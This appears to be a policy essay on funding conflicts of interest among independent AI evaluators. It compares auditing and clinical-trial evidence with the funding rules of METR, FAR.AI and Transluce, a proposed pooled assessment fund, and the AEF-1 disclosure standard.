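Financial auditors have much the same problem as evaluators, because the company they examine usually pays them. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the standard account of how this tempts auditors to be lenient. An auditor who already knows a company's books can do next year's audit more cheaply than a rival, so the auditor can expect some profit from keeping the client, and the client can threaten to take that profit away. But an auditor caught being lenient with one client may lose the others.

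In simplified form, an auditor has a financial reason to go easy on a client when:

expected profit from keeping this client > chance of getting caught × expected profit from all other clients

Suppose an auditor can keep a client worth $1 million in future profit only by reporting dishonestly, with a 10% chance of getting caught and losing every other client. If the other clients are worth $5 million, the expected loss is $500,000, so the auditor gains by being dishonest. If they are worth $50 million, the expected loss is $5 million, and the auditor does better by being honest. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent, because each client matters less to them and they have more to lose.

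A client's share of revenue is only a rough guide to this temptation, which depends on the future profit the auditor expects from the client. A client that pays high fees for work that barely covers its costs therefore has little power over the auditor. No percentage is safe for every auditor, because the threshold depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 10%, the auditor is tempted by any client worth more than a tenth of all the others combined, and if it is 2%, by any client worth more than a fiftieth.

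For an AI evaluator, future grants and access take the place of future profit. Heavy redactions make the work harder for outsiders to check, so an evaluator that slants its findings is less likely to be caught and more tempted to do it, even if the funder's share of revenue stays the same.

Later researchers tested whether auditors go easy on their most important clients. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, pointed out that dependence should be measured at the local offices, which sign the contracts and write the audit reports, rather than across the whole firm, as earlier work had done. The largest client of each of the Big Five accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business, measured by clients' sales, but the average client of a local office made up about 8% of that office's business. Losing a large client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the office's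 partners.

One study covered 6,747 American companies audited by 499 local offices in 1996. It examined which of the 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow received a "going concern" warning, which means that the auditor seriously doubts the company will survive the next year. Important clients received more of these warnings, although they should have received fewer if dependence made auditors lenient. In the full sample, auditors also seemed to give important clients less freedom to adjust their reported profits.

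Reynolds and Francis thought that auditors were protecting their reputations and trying to avoid lawsuits. They noted that a claim for a 10% fall in the value of a company like General Motors would exceed any Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue. AI evaluators face no claims on that scale, so they may have less reason to be strict with an important client.

Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors treat small clients objectively and tested only whether they treat large ones differently, so their study could not have detected leniency towards everyone. The same test would miss an AI evaluator that was too lenient with the whole industry. Reynolds and Francis also estimated each client's importance from its sales, because they didn't have the actual fees.

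The paper has its own funding tie. Francis sent it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000, while the regulator was considering a ban on auditors selling consulting services to the companies they audit. He wrote that he had found no evidence that dependence on fees makes auditors lenient. He signed the letter as KPMG Distinguished Research Professor, and KPMG was one of the five firms in the study. The tie doesn't make the result wrong, but a regulator would want to know about it.

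An Australian study with better data reached a similar result. Jeff Coulton, Sarowar Hossain and Jenny Wang used the fees that 2,939 listed companies actually paid between 2003 and 2017, about 29,000 yearly observations. Because Australian audit partners must sign reports by name, the researchers could calculate each client's share of a partner's audit fees. Audit quality rose with that share, and they found no sign that large consulting fees weakened independence, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Does client 'importance' affect audit partner independence?*. Coulton acknowledged that their measures of quality were noisy. They also couldn't see partners' private clients, so the data overstated some companies' importance to their auditors.

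*Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality* combined the results of many studies and linked higher fees for consulting and other extra services to worse financial reporting, though the studies differed too much for a firm conclusion. There is also evidence that audit quality falls when a partner earns more from a group of companies connected through members of their audit committees. If so, counting each client separately can hide how much the partner depends on the group. Counting an AI evaluator's funders separately can hide the same kind of dependence if they would probably leave together.

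An important client gives auditors a reason to be lenient and a reason to be careful. These studies measure only which reason has the stronger effect on average, so they don't show that auditors are indifferent to money.

### What exists for AI

Most studies of funding in AI count researchers' financial ties without examining their effects. The best-known count is by Abdalla and Abdalla, who checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. The companies included Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist. Of the professors, 77 had received such funding, 72 had not, and the status of the other 118 was unknown.

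Abdalla and Abdalla reported that 52% of the professors with known funding had taken money from these companies. The figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 29%, if none of those with unknown funding had, to 73%, if all of them had. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and had known funding, 19 (58%) had taken money from the companies. Abdalla and Abdalla found this worrying, but the figure for AI professors in general was also 58% (48 of 83), so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethics researchers for grants. When they also counted funding during graduate school and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers had a tie to the companies.

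The study counts a small award from ten years ago the same as a grant that pays for an entire laboratory. It doesn't compare the conclusions of professors with and without industry money, and it acknowledges that it can't prove any intention to influence research. It is mainly useful as a record of how common such ties already were in 2020.

In a more recent count, Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing published between 2000 and 2024. Of these, 28% had at least one author who worked for a company, as did more than a third of those from 2024. Bosten and Kleinberg call every such paper a conflict of interest but did not check whether the findings differed from those of other papers.

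One of two recent studies that compare topics, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Industry-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of work, with 77% of their citations going to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for papers that listed none. The data end in 2022. Papers by a company's own staff might not acknowledge any funder, and would then count as unfunded, making the groups look more alike.

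The other comparison is closer to AI safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended before release, and left most research on bias to the universities. Strauss and colleagues attributed this to commercial incentives and to a belief among many researchers that advanced AI could threaten humanity. The study can't separate these two explanations, and it compares employers, not funders. Universities also neglected some of the same problems. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes areas such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation.

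*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) summarises earlier studies with similar results. They found that AI research, especially by companies and their academic partners, was concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks and methods.

Reviewers who want to allow for funding have to guess how much difference it makes, because nobody has worked out how much weight vendor-funded findings should get. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, describes GitHub's experiments on its own Copilot assistant as rigorous but subject to a conflict of interest. The review favors independent sources such as METR where possible and advises readers to "weight vendor-funded findings accordingly".

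No published study appears to have tested whether AI evaluators that get a larger share of their revenue from developers report more favourable findings. Such a study would be hard to do at present because very few evaluators publish that share and their reports, unlike drug trials, have no common outcome to compare.

There may also be too few reports to detect an effect of funding. Suppose half of independent evaluators' reports were favourable, and developer funding raised that to 64%, as in the drug trials example. A study would need about 200 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 75 system cards discussed at the start contained only about 166 evaluations by outsiders, and the developers chose which ones to cite. A small study that found no effect would therefore be weak evidence that funding has none.

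A better design would have several evaluators with different funders test the same model on the same question. Researchers could then compare the verdicts without having to allow for differences between models. They would still need many such tests, because evaluators also differ in skill and methods.

### Evidence for ties, amounts, shares and control

The presence of a financial tie has the most evidence behind it. Besides the sponsorship studies, Bosten and Kleinberg cite research showing that drug trials were more likely to report positive results if the lead researcher had financial ties to a company. This supports disclosing personal interests as well as the organisation's funding, though, as with the sponsorship studies, the ties may not have caused the positive results.

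There is much less evidence on whether the size of a payment matters. The main medical and AI studies treat funding as present or absent, so they can't show whether $1 million has more effect than $10,000. The best evidence that larger sums matter comes from research on auditors' consulting fees, and the results are mixed.

Some evidence links a funder's share of a single project's cost to the project's findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 92% of trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when it shared the cost. But a company that pays for a whole trial usually has more say in how it is run, and that control may explain the difference. Share of a project's cost also differs from share of revenue, since a funder can pay for all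 of one project while supplying only 2% of the organisation's revenue.

The auditing studies come closest to testing the effect of revenue share, and they found no general tendency for auditors to favour important clients. They do suggest measuring dependence for the team that makes the decisions. If a developer provides 3% of an evaluator's revenue but all the funding for the team that tests its models, the team's 100% dependence is the more useful figure to disclose.

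Control is the hardest to study separately because it so often comes with the money. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or its contractors in only one of them. Among the 409 influential trials, 91% of those with an industry employee as an author favoured the sponsor, compared with 79% of the rest. The figure was 93% when only industry staff had analysed the data and 87% for other trials, a gap that could be due to chance. These simple comparisons don't separate the effects of authorship, analysis and sole funding.

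Internal documents can show how a sponsor used its control over a study. The tobacco company RJ Reynolds started a study of second-hand smoke in 16 American cities and controlled much of the research throughout, according to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*. The study combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. The industry could then use the result to oppose smoking restrictions. Barnes and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the industry's methods are known in such detail because millions of pages of its documents were released.

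Drug companies usually have a lot of control over the trials they pay for, so the medical evidence applies best to evaluations that a developer commissions and can edit or block. It is weak evidence that findings are affected by an unrestricted gift from a developer's employee or a grant from a foundation that owns some of the developer's shares, though either may affect them.

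## Choosing whether to refuse, cap, pool or disclose

An organisation that could take money from AI developers has four main choices. It can refuse the money, accept it up to a limit, accept it only through a fund that someone else controls, or accept it and publish how much it received. The medical and auditing studies don't show which is best, because they compare funders and clients, not rules for accepting money. The choice therefore depends on what each rule prevents and what the organisation gives up by following it.

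### How METR came to refuse employees' gifts

METR has tightened its rule over time. In a post that probably dates from 2025, since a reply to it places the 2024 Audacious Project grant "last year", Barnes said METR was open to employees' gifts as long as they made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it took nothing from AI companies, their executives, or people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It added that it was much stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality". Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported on 15 September that METR was refusing gifts from any employee of the companies it evaluates. METR therefore seems to have adopted the full ban between March and September 2026.

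METR's donation page states the ban without explaining it. The reason METR gave in March presumably still applies, but by then it could also afford to be stricter. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, put useful funding for 2026 at around $5 million for each of its three main areas of work, or $15 million in all. Donors committed nearly five times as much, $71 million, over six months of 2026, though some of it may be for later years.

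The old limit would also have become very loose. It let employees give up to half of the total, which is as much as everyone else combined. With $71 million from other donors, METR could have accepted almost $71 million more from people who work for the companies it assesses. Gifts on that scale had become plausible because many Anthropic employees were about to become rich.

### What refusal prevents and what it costs

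If a research organization refuses a developer's money, the developer can't threaten to withdraw it. Refusal also avoids arguments about how much is too much, and it is easy to explain to readers. An organization can keep to this policy even when the work is expensive. METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI supplied tokens for the analysis, and METR valued those tokens at about $400,000.

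The rule is harder to apply when money arrives in batches or through pooled funds. METR receives gifts made through every.org, an online donation platform, in batches, so it may have to rely on ineligible donors not to give. The UK's AI Security Institute, which METR lists among its supporters, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund to which OpenAI contributes. Nothing suggests that METR has had a grant from that fund, but if it did, about a fifth of the money would be OpenAI's. An organisation that refuses developers' money needs to decide in advance whether it will accept that money through a pooled fund.

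Critics of refusal worry that it leaves evaluators without enough money to do their work. In her 2025 post, Barnes wrote that fundraising limited METR's recruiting to some degree. A year later, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, she said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. So refusal hasn't left METR without enough money to operate. But METR is the best-known evaluator, and a new group with three staff and no reputation could not expect foundations to replace the gifts it turned down.

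A more serious worry is that organisations that refuse developers' money end up relying on a few foundations. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no contributions from frontier developers or their employees. Its rule is about as strict as METR's, yet it relied mainly on Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. METR has a wider range of funders. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient in 2022, and that METR later diversified its funding on purpose.

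Diversifying among foundations may help less than it seems. The Next Web points out that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same few companies. An evaluator could refuse money from all AI developers and their employees and still depend on AI share prices.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also argues that METR's financial independence "shifted the problem rather than solving it", because developers still decide whether to give it access. METR's account of leaving some unflattering claims out of its frontier risk report supports this. But this is a weak argument for taking developers' money, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for both access and funding has two reasons to please it.

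Refusing company money also shifts costs to donors. When METR assesses a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars without charging, charities and individuals pay for work that the company might well have bought. Those donations could have supported research that no company would pay for.

### FAR.AI's cap

FAR.AI gives this reason for charging developers. Under its consulting policy, it asks for-profit developers to pay market rates where practical, so that charitable money doesn't subsidise them, and offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. To limit its dependence on these fees, it caps developers' money at 10% of its annual revenue. The cap applies to all for-profit developers combined, so a single company could account for the full 10%. It also covers charities acting on a developer's behalf, so a company can't avoid the limit by setting up a foundation.

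The amount a cap allows depends on the organisation's other income. If developers supply D and everyone else supplies O, the rule is:

D ≤ 0.10 × (D + O), which simplifies to D ≤ O ÷ 9

An organisation can therefore accept another $1 million from developers if it raises $9 million elsewhere, even if all the extra developer money goes to one sensitive project.

An organisation can also exceed the cap because of accounting rules, even when its relationship with a developer hasn't changed. If the invented evaluator recorded its whole three-year grant in the first year, a contract with developer B worth $1 million a year would be 5.6% of revenue in the first year and 16.7% in the second and third. A cap works better when applied to a three-year average, or to revenue spread over the years it pays for.

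The largest gap in FAR.AI's policy is that it doesn't mention developers' employees. In March 2026 Transformer reported that FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the research institute MIRI had no published policy on gifts from these employees. Transluce received 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of two developers, but it would have scored zero on FAR.AI's test and passed. Employees' gifts also increase how much FAR.AI can accept from developers, because the formula counts those gifts as coming from "everyone else". A $9 million donation from an Anthropic engineer would let FAR.AI accept another $1 million from Anthropic.

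Outsiders may also have trouble checking whether FAR.AI stays under its cap. The cap covers all revenue from developers, but FAR.AI promises to publish only the fraction that comes from consulting for them. If a developer also gave a grant, the published figure would be too low.

### Where 10% and 15% come from

FAR.AI doesn't explain in its policy why it chose 10%, but regulators have used similar numbers for auditors and credit rating agencies, which also examine companies that pay them. For auditors, the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants and the EU's 2014 audit regulation both use 15%. For rating agencies, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses 10%. The consequences of exceeding these limits differ a good deal.

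| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| International ethics code, for audits of "public interest entities" such as listed companies | One client supplies more than 15% of the audit firm's total fees for two years in a row | The firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before it gives its opinion. The public must be told. After five years the firm must resign, unless there is a compelling public interest in its staying |
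| EU audit regulation, for similar companies | One client supplies more than 15% of total fees in each of three years in a row | The firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. The committee considers a review by another auditor. If the fees stay above 15%, it decides whether the firm may continue, for two more years at most |
| SEC rule for registered rating agencies | A client that asked for a rating supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year | The agency may not issue or maintain that rating |

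These numbers are round figures that regulators thought reasonable, not measurements of the point at which judgement starts to fail. The international code allows up to 30% over five years before it calls for an outside review of a less prominent client's audit. That allowance reflects how much the public relies on the accounts more than any difference in the auditor's temptation. When the SEC adopted its rule in 2007, it reasoned that an agency would find it hard to stay impartial towards such a large client. DeAngelo's model of auditing also implies that no single percentage could be right for everyone.

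A limit on each client's share of revenue can also miss the worst cases. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue and too little to trigger either 15% test. Andersen's Houston office, which ran the audit, depended on Enron far more, but these rules mainly measure dependence across the whole firm.

A simpler reason the limits fit AI evaluators badly is that there are too few possible clients. An evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least seven clients to keep each at or below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. Transluce's published policy names seven frontier developers as examples: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. If those were the only customers, an evaluator could meet the 15% limit only by charging all seven almost the same amount, and it could not meet the 10% limit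 at all. New evaluators would have the most trouble, because an evaluator's first contract makes up all of its fees. The SEC soon ran into this problem and in 2008 gave two small rating agencies, LACE Financial and Realpoint, temporary exemptions from the 10% rule.

A nonprofit can meet the limits more easily because donations raise its total revenue, so fees make up a smaller share. But the rules were written for fees from the companies being evaluated, and a nonprofit's biggest funder is often a foundation, not one of those companies. An evaluator could get 5% of its revenue from developers and 90% from one donor with a large stake in Anthropic, and none of the three rules would apply.

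The most useful part of the accountants' code is its gradual response when a firm crosses the threshold. The firm starts by getting a second opinion, and it has several years to find other clients before it has to leave. Another audit firm can take over from one that resigns, but there might be no comparable replacement if METR had to stop assessing a developer. An evaluator would therefore do better to bring in an outside reviewer when it exceeds a set percentage than to treat that percentage as a ban.

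### Transluce's disclosure rule

Transluce accepts money from developers' employees, and its policy would let it accept money from developers themselves, including payment for evaluations. It had carried out no paid evaluations as of 3 November 2026, when it last updated the policy. Under METR's rule, Transluce would have had to forgo 38% of its 2025 revenue.

Transluce's policy requires more than publishing a percentage. Transluce refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a scientific question off limits, and the organisation itself won't hold shares in AI developers. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse or dependant. If a developer pays for an evaluation, both Transluce and the developer must disclose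 it.

Transluce also promises to state, with each set of findings on a system, whether it has received funding from the system's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or employees of either. This matters now because OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with the assessors METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce got far more of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, than from employees of OpenAI, which someone reading a harsh report on OpenAI would want to know. OpenAI evidently didn't see METR's refusal or Transluce's acceptance as a reason to exclude either of them.

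The yearly figures cover 2025 and may already be out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock, and some of that money may since have gone to groups such as Transluce. Publishing the revenue shares every quarter would help, as would giving the year-to-date figure in each report.

Transluce's policy sets no ceiling, so if employees' gifts rose from 38% of revenue to 80%, Transluce could publish the new number and still comply. Being honest about such a tie can make it seem acceptable, and there is some evidence that disclosure can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who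 kept it secret, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the inflation.

The advisers in that experiment had no reputation to protect and no colleagues to check their work, so the effect may be smaller for a research organisation. But the second finding probably still applies, because readers who learn that 32% of an evaluator's money came from Anthropic employees have no good way to work out how much less to trust its report on Claude.

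### Putting the money in a pool

The Alignment Project separates funding from project selection. OpenAI supplied $7.5 million of its roughly $34 million, but the UK's AI Security Institute selects the projects through its existing process. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers OpenAI's grant. A researcher who publishes something OpenAI dislikes has little reason to fear losing their grant, since a government body awarded it.

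However, the Alignment Project funds alignment research and wasn't designed to pay for inspections of its own backers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pool to pay for such inspections. Leading developers would each contribute a sum tied to their investment in general-purpose AI, for example 0.05% of capital spending. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, this comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

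The proposal includes several protections besides the pool. Assessors would need a track record and strong internal security to qualify. The fund would rotate assessors after a set period with one company and give them a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Rotation may be the hardest to carry out, because it requires several assessors who can do each job.

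To support their case, Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron and claim that research on auditing shows a systematic bias towards management. The evidence is more mixed, since the studies of auditors' most important clients found no general leniency towards them. The argument for a pool doesn't really depend on this claim. Even if most assessors resist pressure from the companies that pay them, readers can't tell which ones do, and a pool would remove some of the doubt.

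Contributions to the pool are voluntary in this plan, and the first money would come through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are the companies to be assessed. If the fund hired an assessor whose reports were consistently harsh, the largest contributors could leave or privately ask for a different assessor next time. That pressure would fall on the fund's managers instead of the assessors. This is an improvement because the managers don't write the reports, but they still choose the next assessor.

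The fund might also leave an assessor that used to have five clients with only one, and a single unfavourable decision by the fund's managers could then put the assessor out of business. The formula for contributions also has a loophole. A developer that rents computing power has much less capital spending than one that builds data centres, so it could pay very little unless the fund counted rent as well.

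Companies couldn't threaten to leave a fund paid for by a compulsory levy. But the levy would require a law, and the fund would depend on whichever government collected the money.

### The four rules applied to one budget

The table shows which funding each rule would let the hypothetical evaluator accept. The last column assumes an assessment fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose and a ban on developers paying assessors directly.

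| Funding | METR: refuse | FAR.AI: cap | Transluce: disclose | Assessment fund: pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4m from a foundation with shares in A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but outside the published percentages | Allowed |
| $2.5m from A's employees | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed, published as 25% | Allowed |
| $1m contract with B | Forbidden | Allowed, exactly at the limit | Allowed, published as 10% | Forbidden, though B can pay into the fund |
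| $2.5m from governments | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| $1.5m in tokens from A | Allowed | Allowed, unless tokens count as revenue | Allowed, disclosed in the work that uses them | Allowed |
| Cash remaining | $6.5m | $10m | $10m | $9m, plus anything the fund awards |

Refusal is the only rule that costs the evaluator a large part of its budget, 35% in this case. It ends the evaluator's financial dependence on B but barely reduces its dependence on A, because the foundation's grant grows from 40% of the cash to 62%. With tokens included, A and its ties supplied 70% of the evaluator's support before the refusal and 69% afterwards.

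The evaluator's current funding is just within the 10% cap. If A's employees stopped giving, B's unchanged $1 million would rise to 13% of revenue, which is over the cap. If the tokens counted as revenue, developers' share would be 22%, and the evaluator would have to give up $1.5 million of cash or tokens. If employees' gifts counted but tokens did not, it would have to give up nearly $2.8 million. The definition of "developer money" therefore matters more here than whether the limit is 10% or 15%. The exact wording of the limit also matters, because FAR.AI's policy allows B's 10%, whereas the SEC's rule, which applies at 10% or more, would stop a rating agency from rating B.

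None of the four rules forbids the foundation's $4 million, the largest sum in the budget, and none requires the evaluator to mention the foundation's shares in A. Banning such grants outright would not make sense, because so many of the field's donors have similar holdings. The evaluator could instead disclose the shares and adopt the accountants' practice of getting a second opinion. Someone with no ties to a developer would review each report on it before publication whenever that developer, its employees and the foundations that own its shares together supplied more than 15% of the evaluator's revenue.

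In this example the evaluator would need an outside reviewer for its reports on A but not for those on B, and a few weeks of a reviewer's time would cost far less than giving up $3.5 million a year. But the reviewer would have to see the same evidence as the evaluator, including whatever A wanted redacted from the public version. A would have to agree to that, so the evaluator should ask for it in the access agreement before the work begins.

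## Standards and laws for evaluators

METR, FAR.AI and Transluce each wrote their own rules about money. A shared standard would save readers from having to learn a different policy for each evaluator, and a law could stop an evaluator from relaxing its rules when money runs short. The main standard so far is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to use it.

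The evaluators largely wrote the standard themselves. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to it, and the AI Evaluator Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce. This is common in a new profession, because few outsiders understand the work well enough to regulate it. American accountants wrote their own auditing standards for decades, until Enron collapsed and Congress created a board to oversee audits of listed companies.

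### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks evaluators to disclose

Under Requirement 2.2, the developer of the system under evaluation must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The requirement gives no percentage, so it is unclear how much funding amounts to control. A developer that owned the evaluator would clearly break the rule, but one that supplied 40% of the evaluator's revenue in unrestricted gifts might not, since it would have no formal power over the evaluator.

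Under Requirement 2.3 of AEF-1, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, but they have a lot of freedom over what it contains. Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with this requirement. METR also reports on its compliance with AEF-1, but it refuses the kind of employee donations that made up 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025.

Requirement 2.4 deals with what evaluators must disclose alongside each evaluation. It covers any potential conflict of interest relevant to the work and names some in particular:

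- shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator
- direct equity in the household of someone working on the evaluation
- staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors"

Transluce's policy defines "direct equity" as a holding tied to the value of one company, as opposed to a diversified fund.

Because these questions are part of a disclosure requirement, answering "yes" doesn't seem to disqualify an evaluator. A member of its team could be paid by the developer's main rival, and the evaluation could still meet requirement 2.4 if the evaluator disclosed this. The evaluator's own policy might not prevent it either. For example, Transluce's minimum rule on recusal doesn't automatically bar a developer's employee from evaluating a competitor's systems.

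### The September letter

Nine months after AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter has over 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It calls on every frontier developer to take in several embedded evaluators with different expertise, give them the same access as senior risk staff, and let them speak directly to the board. It also calls for evaluators to be open about their methods and the terms of their access, and to be protected from retaliation if their conclusions are unflattering.

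The letter's financial requests are that frontier AI companies not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the evaluators' findings. Unlike requirement 2.2, these conditions also cover the developer's competitors. They seem to rule out Accenture as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, because Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products.

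The letter is not binding. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the signatories' employers have not promised to follow it. One signatory, Samira Nedungadi, leads engineering for the AI team at SecureBio. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish its review of Anthropic's risk report.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, a British evaluator, is closer to what the letter describes. According to the main terms, which thezvi quotes, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy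 and security.

Apollo also agreed not to publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but employees' warnings are often most valuable when no document backs them up. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The letter doesn't object to evaluators charging developers a fee, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Apollo Research also accepts fees in general, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as they do in larger, well-established industries. METR's refusal of such fees therefore goes beyond what the field's own standard-setters ask for.

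### Former jobs and job offers

After Bak-Coleman published his map of the Forum's ties to industry, people involved in the project pointed him to the AEF-1 standard. In early December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard is full of loopholes that other fields closed long ago. He noted that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI and that roughly a third are to the authors' own work, although medicine has studied conflicts of interest for decades.

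Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and founds an evaluator that his father's charity helps to fund. While the brother is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus shares. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

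He seems to be right about the questions. But requirement 2.4 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and a job offer from the company under evaluation is obviously one, so the brother could answer every specific question truthfully and still break the standard. People filling in a checklist tend to answer only the listed questions, and readers who see a row of "no" answers may assume there is nothing else to know.

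The employment question covers only current jobs, and Bak-Coleman found three cases that it missed:

- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's frontier risk report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.
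- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is credited in the system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The job talks are the most worrying of the three. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was due to list on the stock market the same month that METR published, and a job there would probably have come with shares. However, Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told readers about the conflict even though the checklist didn't require it, which is how the general duty should work. It is harder to say whether someone in that position should have stayed on the team.

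The international ethics code for accountants requires members of an audit team to tell their firm when they start discussing a job with the client, so that the firm can consider taking them off the audit. AEF-1 could easily include a similar rule for evaluators. The rule would be a small burden, since job talks usually involve one person at a time.

A rule on past jobs is harder to get right. The scientific journal *PNAS* uses a 48-month window, which for AI evaluators would cover many of the people who know most about how developers work. Readers also can't infer from a past job which way someone leans, because some people leave a company on bad terms. A reasonable compromise might be to ask for disclosure over four years but recusal only in the first. Readers would then learn about jobs like Cunningham's, and METR wouldn't lose his expertise for long.

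### Relatives, future access and donors

AEF-1 covers direct equity owned by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. Bak-Coleman objects that this leaves out other relatives, friends and colleagues. In his example, a man whose sister owned all his former shares would have nothing to declare.

AEF-1 is stronger on shares than Bak-Coleman suggests. Its list of family members matches the US Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of an auditor's immediate family almost word for word, so it draws the line for investments about where American auditing does. But the SEC's rules on jobs cover more relatives. An audit firm can lose its independence if the parent, sibling or grown-up child of someone on the audit has a role at the client that could affect the client's accounts. The equivalent question for AI evaluators would be whether a close relative is an executive at the developer or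 works on the system under evaluation. Friends and colleagues are harder to cover in such a small field.

A checklist can't do much about an evaluator's hope of getting access next time. Under AEF-1, an evaluator can disclose what access it had and that the developer may end it, but the developer can still end it. The September letter addresses the problem more directly. It calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can rely on after they publish criticism. Neither would stop a developer from declining to renew an agreement. A developer could commit to a fixed term so that it couldn't end the evaluator's access early because of one bad report, but the problem would return as the end of the term approached.

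Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1's general duty could cover such stakes, but evaluators can disclose only what they know, and many have never asked their donors. Transluce's policy has the same gap. A checklist question about the main donors' direct holdings would at least show whether the evaluator had tried to find out.

### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

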